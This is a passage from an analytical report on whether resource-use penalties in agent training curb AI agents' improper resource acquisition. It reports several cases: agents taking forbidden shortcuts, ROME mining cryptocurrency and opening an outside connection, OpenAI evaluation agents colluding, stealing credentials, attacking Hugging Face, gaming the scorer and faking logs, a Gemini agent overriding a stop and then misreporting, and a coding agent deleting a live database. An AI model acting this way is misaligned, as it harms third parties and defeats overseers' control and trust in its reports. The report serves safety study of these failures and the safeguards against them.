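| Stage of training | Answers that showed the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
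| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Much of the early rise in the rate came before reinforcement learning began. The rate then peaked and fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, tested at only two points, the rate fell from 35.5% after training on the example answers to 22.4% at the end of training.

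Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks answers to mathematics and coding problems gives a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. This is plausible, and it is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning always strengthens such tendencies. It is weaker evidence about agents that use real tools, because the model only wrote about what it would do, and none of the six categories is specifically about resource acquisition.

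The measurement is also rough. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average but on only 55% at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain. The researchers capped every answer at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions of the model reasoned for longer, more of their answers may have been cut off before they reached a plan, which would lower the rate even if the model's inclinations hadn't changed.

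The study doesn't compare training with and without a penalty on resource use, so we can't tell from it whether thrift contributed to the decline. Its results suggest that a test of such a penalty should measure agents at several points, since comparisons at step 200 and at the end would have led to opposite conclusions.

### What a penalty would change

Improper acquisition seems to be uncommon in recent models when an honest route is available. Results in *Instrumental Choices* imply a rate of about 2% when the task forbade the shortcut and left the official route open. A penalty on every call would also affect all the other runs, including the calls agents make to read policies and check their work. It would have to reduce improper acquisition a lot to justify making those runs much worse.

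Penalties will probably have the least effect when agents have the most to gain from acquiring resources. Once the official route has failed, a single transfer of credits can turn certain failure into success. A penalty high enough to deter the transfer would leave the agent unable to do useful work, as with the password that greatly improved an agent's chances.

A penalty could also bring the temptation about. Imagine an agent that values success at 1 but is reluctant to break rules, and suppose that this reluctance is equivalent to a loss of 0.5. The official route takes 25 calls and the improper shortcut takes 5. If both are certain to succeed, the agent values them as follows:

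| Penalty per call | Official route | Improper shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

When the penalty exceeds 0.025 per call, the agent prefers the shortcut. At 0.05, the official route is worth less than doing nothing, so the agent is in much the same position as if that route were blocked. The recruiting agents faced a similar choice when the cost target fell below the legal wage. If the shortcut took more calls than the official route, for instance because the agent had to hunt for a password, the penalty would instead make the agent more reluctant to use it. Developers therefore need to know which route takes more calls in the tasks they train on.

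The best argument for a penalty on resource use is that it could teach agents to stop sooner. In PropensityBench, GPT-4o made about 69% of its harmful calls after the first pressure message and the turns that followed it, so an agent that had abandoned the task by then would have avoided those calls. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is only about 26%, because it usually gave in to the pressure early. A penalty that applies to failed runs encourages agents to stop sooner, and a hard cap forces them to, but a penalty that applies only to successful runs does neither.

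Stopping is also easier if the agent has an acceptable way to do it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the three tasks with the most cases on the two Gemini models, this time with an official route that couldn't finish the job. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers added a tool for reporting the obstacle and counted a valid report as completing the task, the number fell to 4 of 18, and the other 14 runs ended with an accepted report. A general reminder of the policy and a specific rule in the prompt each also reduced it to 4, but most of those agents then left the task unfinished.

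The samples are small, and the tool didn't stop every agent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode the maintenance stop, finished the deployment, and then reported that it had been blocked. Developers who reward such reports would need to check what the agent had already changed when it filed one.

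## Incidents in which agents took resources or destroyed data

Agents have also taken resources and destroyed data outside tests designed to tempt them. One agent diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining during its training. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation. Another deleted a start-up's database while doing routine work. A penalty on resource use would have measured very different things in each case.

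### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes code and runs commands. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers, some of which probed the internal network and some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred over several training runs, at times when the agent was running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the commands itself.

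In one case, the agent opened a connection from a training server to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall and reach the server. The team also found GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, mining cryptocurrency instead of training. Neither the connection nor the mining was part of an assigned task or helped complete one.

The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning and offers no other explanation. It reports no reasoning in which ROME planned to earn money or keep computing power for later, so the team's evidence does not show that ROME mined to fund itself.

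The team rewarded ROME only when its work passed every test for the task. It then divided the credit among the steps of a successful run:

credit for a step = γ^(steps remaining) × final reward

If γ were 0.9, for example, a step ten steps before the end would get about 35% as much credit as the last one. The team says this tends to shorten runs, but the formula doesn't penalize resource use, such as processor time. Every step in a successful run gets some credit, so if a run that included mining passed its tests under this formula, training would have made the mining slightly more likely too.

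A penalty on calls would probably have counted the mining as one or two commands, about the same as reading two files. In theory, even that would deter mining, because mining did nothing for the task. But an agent that cared only about reward would have had no reason to mine even without a penalty, so it is hard to predict how an agent that did mine would respond to losing 0.02 of reward.

A penalty on processor time could have sent a much stronger signal, depending on how the developers measured that time. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per GPU-hour and the agent starts a miner on eight GPUs. After five hours, the penalty is 0.40. If the task ends after 20 minutes and the developers calculate the reward then, they count fewer than three GPU-hours and subtract about 0.03. If they count every GPU reserved for the task, whether busy or idle, the mining adds nothing to the penalty.

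The team had parts of such a meter. Its software runs each task in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and can report how much computing each sandbox uses. But the mining used GPUs the team had set aside for training, and the team doesn't say whether any sandbox's figures included those GPUs.

The firewall revealed the mining but didn't prevent the outside connection. A rule allowing traffic only to approved addresses would have blocked that connection and probably the mining, since miners normally have to reach an outside network. The team's software can set such rules for each sandbox. A meter on the GPUs would have added a second alarm that could work even if the agent had disguised its traffic.

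### Agents that broke out of an evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

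Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack was mainly a search for information about the scorer. The investigators had AI agents classify 100 of the agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Much of this effort was unnecessary, because within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their logs and disqualify them, a check that OpenAI did not run.

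These findings are somewhat uncertain. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The researchers caught several errors in the agents' work and expect that they missed others.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to rewards in training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, which OpenAI had also trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI hasn't published the full reward, so we can't tell whether training included a penalty on resource use.

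The incident gives some support to limits on resource use. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, which fits the exposure argument. Task difficulty also mattered. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

A penalty that also applied to failed runs might have taught the agents to give up sooner. At 0.0005 per call, 2,000 more calls would cancel the whole value of a success, so days of work on an impossible task would not be worthwhile. But the same penalty would rule out honest work of that length, and developers want persistent models partly for such work. A penalty on successful runs alone would have done little, because it would not apply to long failures.

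A penalty on resource use wouldn't have made the agents honest either. Apart from stopping, the option that used the fewest resources was to submit the answer they had already worked out. A strong penalty would have favoured that over a long attack on another company, so Hugging Face would have been safer, but the test scores would have been false.

Agents that found access used metered resources to do so, which saved the other agents from having to use as much. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a credential takes 1,000 calls and copying one from the board takes 5. With a penalty of 0.0005 per call, the finder loses 0.50 and each of the others loses 0.0025. If 700 agents use the credential, they average about 6 calls each. A penalty would have to deter every agent capable of finding a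 credential, because any one of them could supply the rest.

The agents also took over a sandbox that someone else had rented from a cloud company. OpenAI's meters could have counted the commands that agents sent there, but not the computing done on the rented machine. A penalty on resource use makes such unmetered resources more attractive to agents.

OpenAI gave the agents fixed budgets, which strictly capped each run but didn't limit what the agents could do as a group. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, so the work continued beyond the first agent's limit. When an experiment was likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried it, agents organising the effort recruited others that had little budget left. One agent with a very large budget also agreed to sacrifice its run after others pressed it.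 A cap on the whole evaluation would have limited the total the agents used.

The agents also learned to fake entries in their own logs. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained a false command or output, though every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small test. A count of calls from such a log might still be correct, but a risk-weighted penalty based on the recorded commands could be too low if the log showed a harmless command in place of a dangerous one.

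Heavy resource use did alert OpenAI to a problem once, before the attack. On July 4, agents sent so much traffic to the shared service that it failed. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken control of the service, and closed the route they had used. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents found another way onto the internet the next day.

A large share of the agents stopped running at the same time early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack only on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. It then shut down the evaluation.

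Stronger isolation would have addressed the problem more directly than a penalty. The agents needed the shared service to install software, but it also gave them a way to communicate and a route to the internet. In preliminary experiments that OpenAI has since run, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of its original level. Another OpenAI safeguard, a second model that reviews risky calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. Beyond these safeguards, a penalty on resource use could have shortened runs on hopeless tasks.

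### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, who said a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, removed everything. The outage lasted 30 hours.

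According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It used a token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found. PocketOS hadn't realized that the token allowed deletions. The company eventually recovered the data. Some details come from the agent's own explanation, and The Verge advises caution about them.

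A penalty could only have affected the model's behavior through habits it learned in training. Anthropic hasn't published the rewards it used to train Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's published length penalty applied to its own Composer model, so it isn't evidence of how Claude learned to behave.

The deletion used almost no resources by any measure, since it took one request, a few seconds and a little text. It might even have lowered the company's cloud bill by ending the charge for storing the data. With a penalty of 0.03 per call, the agent would lose 0.03 by deleting the volume and at least 0.06 by asking Crane what it contained and then making a safer repair. A penalty might have discouraged the agent from searching for a token, which also takes calls, but once the agent had the token, the penalty would have favoured the deletion.

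PocketOS could have avoided the loss by restricting the agent's access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that the agent was working on live systems, not only in a test environment. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway's design made the damage worse, because deleting the database also deleted the backups. Backups under a separate account would have survived. A delay before deletions became permanent would have given Crane time to cancel, and a check on destructive commands, like the one in the ROME team's agent software, could have stopped the request. A resource-use penalty would have added nothing useful to these safeguards.

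### What the meters would have recorded

The table compares what developers could have counted in each incident. Some entries are estimates because no report gives a full record of resource use.

| Quantity | ROME | OpenAI's agents | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Probably a few to start the mining | Very many | One for the deletion |
| Processor time | High, if the count includes background jobs | High, but without the work on the rented machine | Almost none |
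| Money | Little extra, if the team had already paid for the GPUs | High | Possibly a saving |
| Access | A connection to an outside address | Stolen credentials and new administrator accounts | A token that allowed deletions |

Only the record of access would have contained a warning in every case. For example, OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Developers could list the accounts, credentials and outside connections available to each agent, and review the list while the agent works. At PocketOS, someone would also have had to check what the token allowed.

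A meter can help people detect problems even if it doesn't affect the agent's reward, but someone has to notice the reading. METR (2026) reported a theft from its own systems in which a human attacker got an agent to reveal a key, then used it for three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of AI model credits. METR missed the theft partly because it often runs very large jobs and was used to seeing odd errors about usage limits.

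Training agents to use less might make such alarms more reliable. Eight GPUs running all night are much easier to spot when a coding task normally takes ten minutes on one processor than when thousands of agents have permission to run for days. This benefit is plausible, but none of these incidents tests it.

### What case reports leave out

People publish incidents that are dramatic or embarrassing enough to attract attention. They rarely report an agent that runs up a slightly larger bill than necessary, or one that stops after three calls and never finds the password it would have misused. If using fewer resources prevents incidents, published reports can't show how many.

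The reports also give little information about how often agents go wrong. The ROME team gives no rate for the mining, and the PocketOS deletion is one run out of an unknown number. OpenAI's case gives a rough rate, with about 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands on the message board, but OpenAI ran them with unusually large budgets and reduced safeguards, so ordinary users' agents may behave quite differently.

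Most developers don't publish their reward functions, so it is also hard to tell whether a penalty contributed to an incident. An agent might delete data without checking because training penalized extra calls, or because it misunderstood the task. The PocketOS reports fit either explanation.

Better records could settle some of these questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate how training and deployment contributed to the worst ones. METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major companies. To learn how penalties affect harm, the companies would also need to log ordinary runs and record the penalty each agent had trained under. They could then compare how often agents trained under heavier and lighter penalties caused harm on similar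 tasks with similar access.
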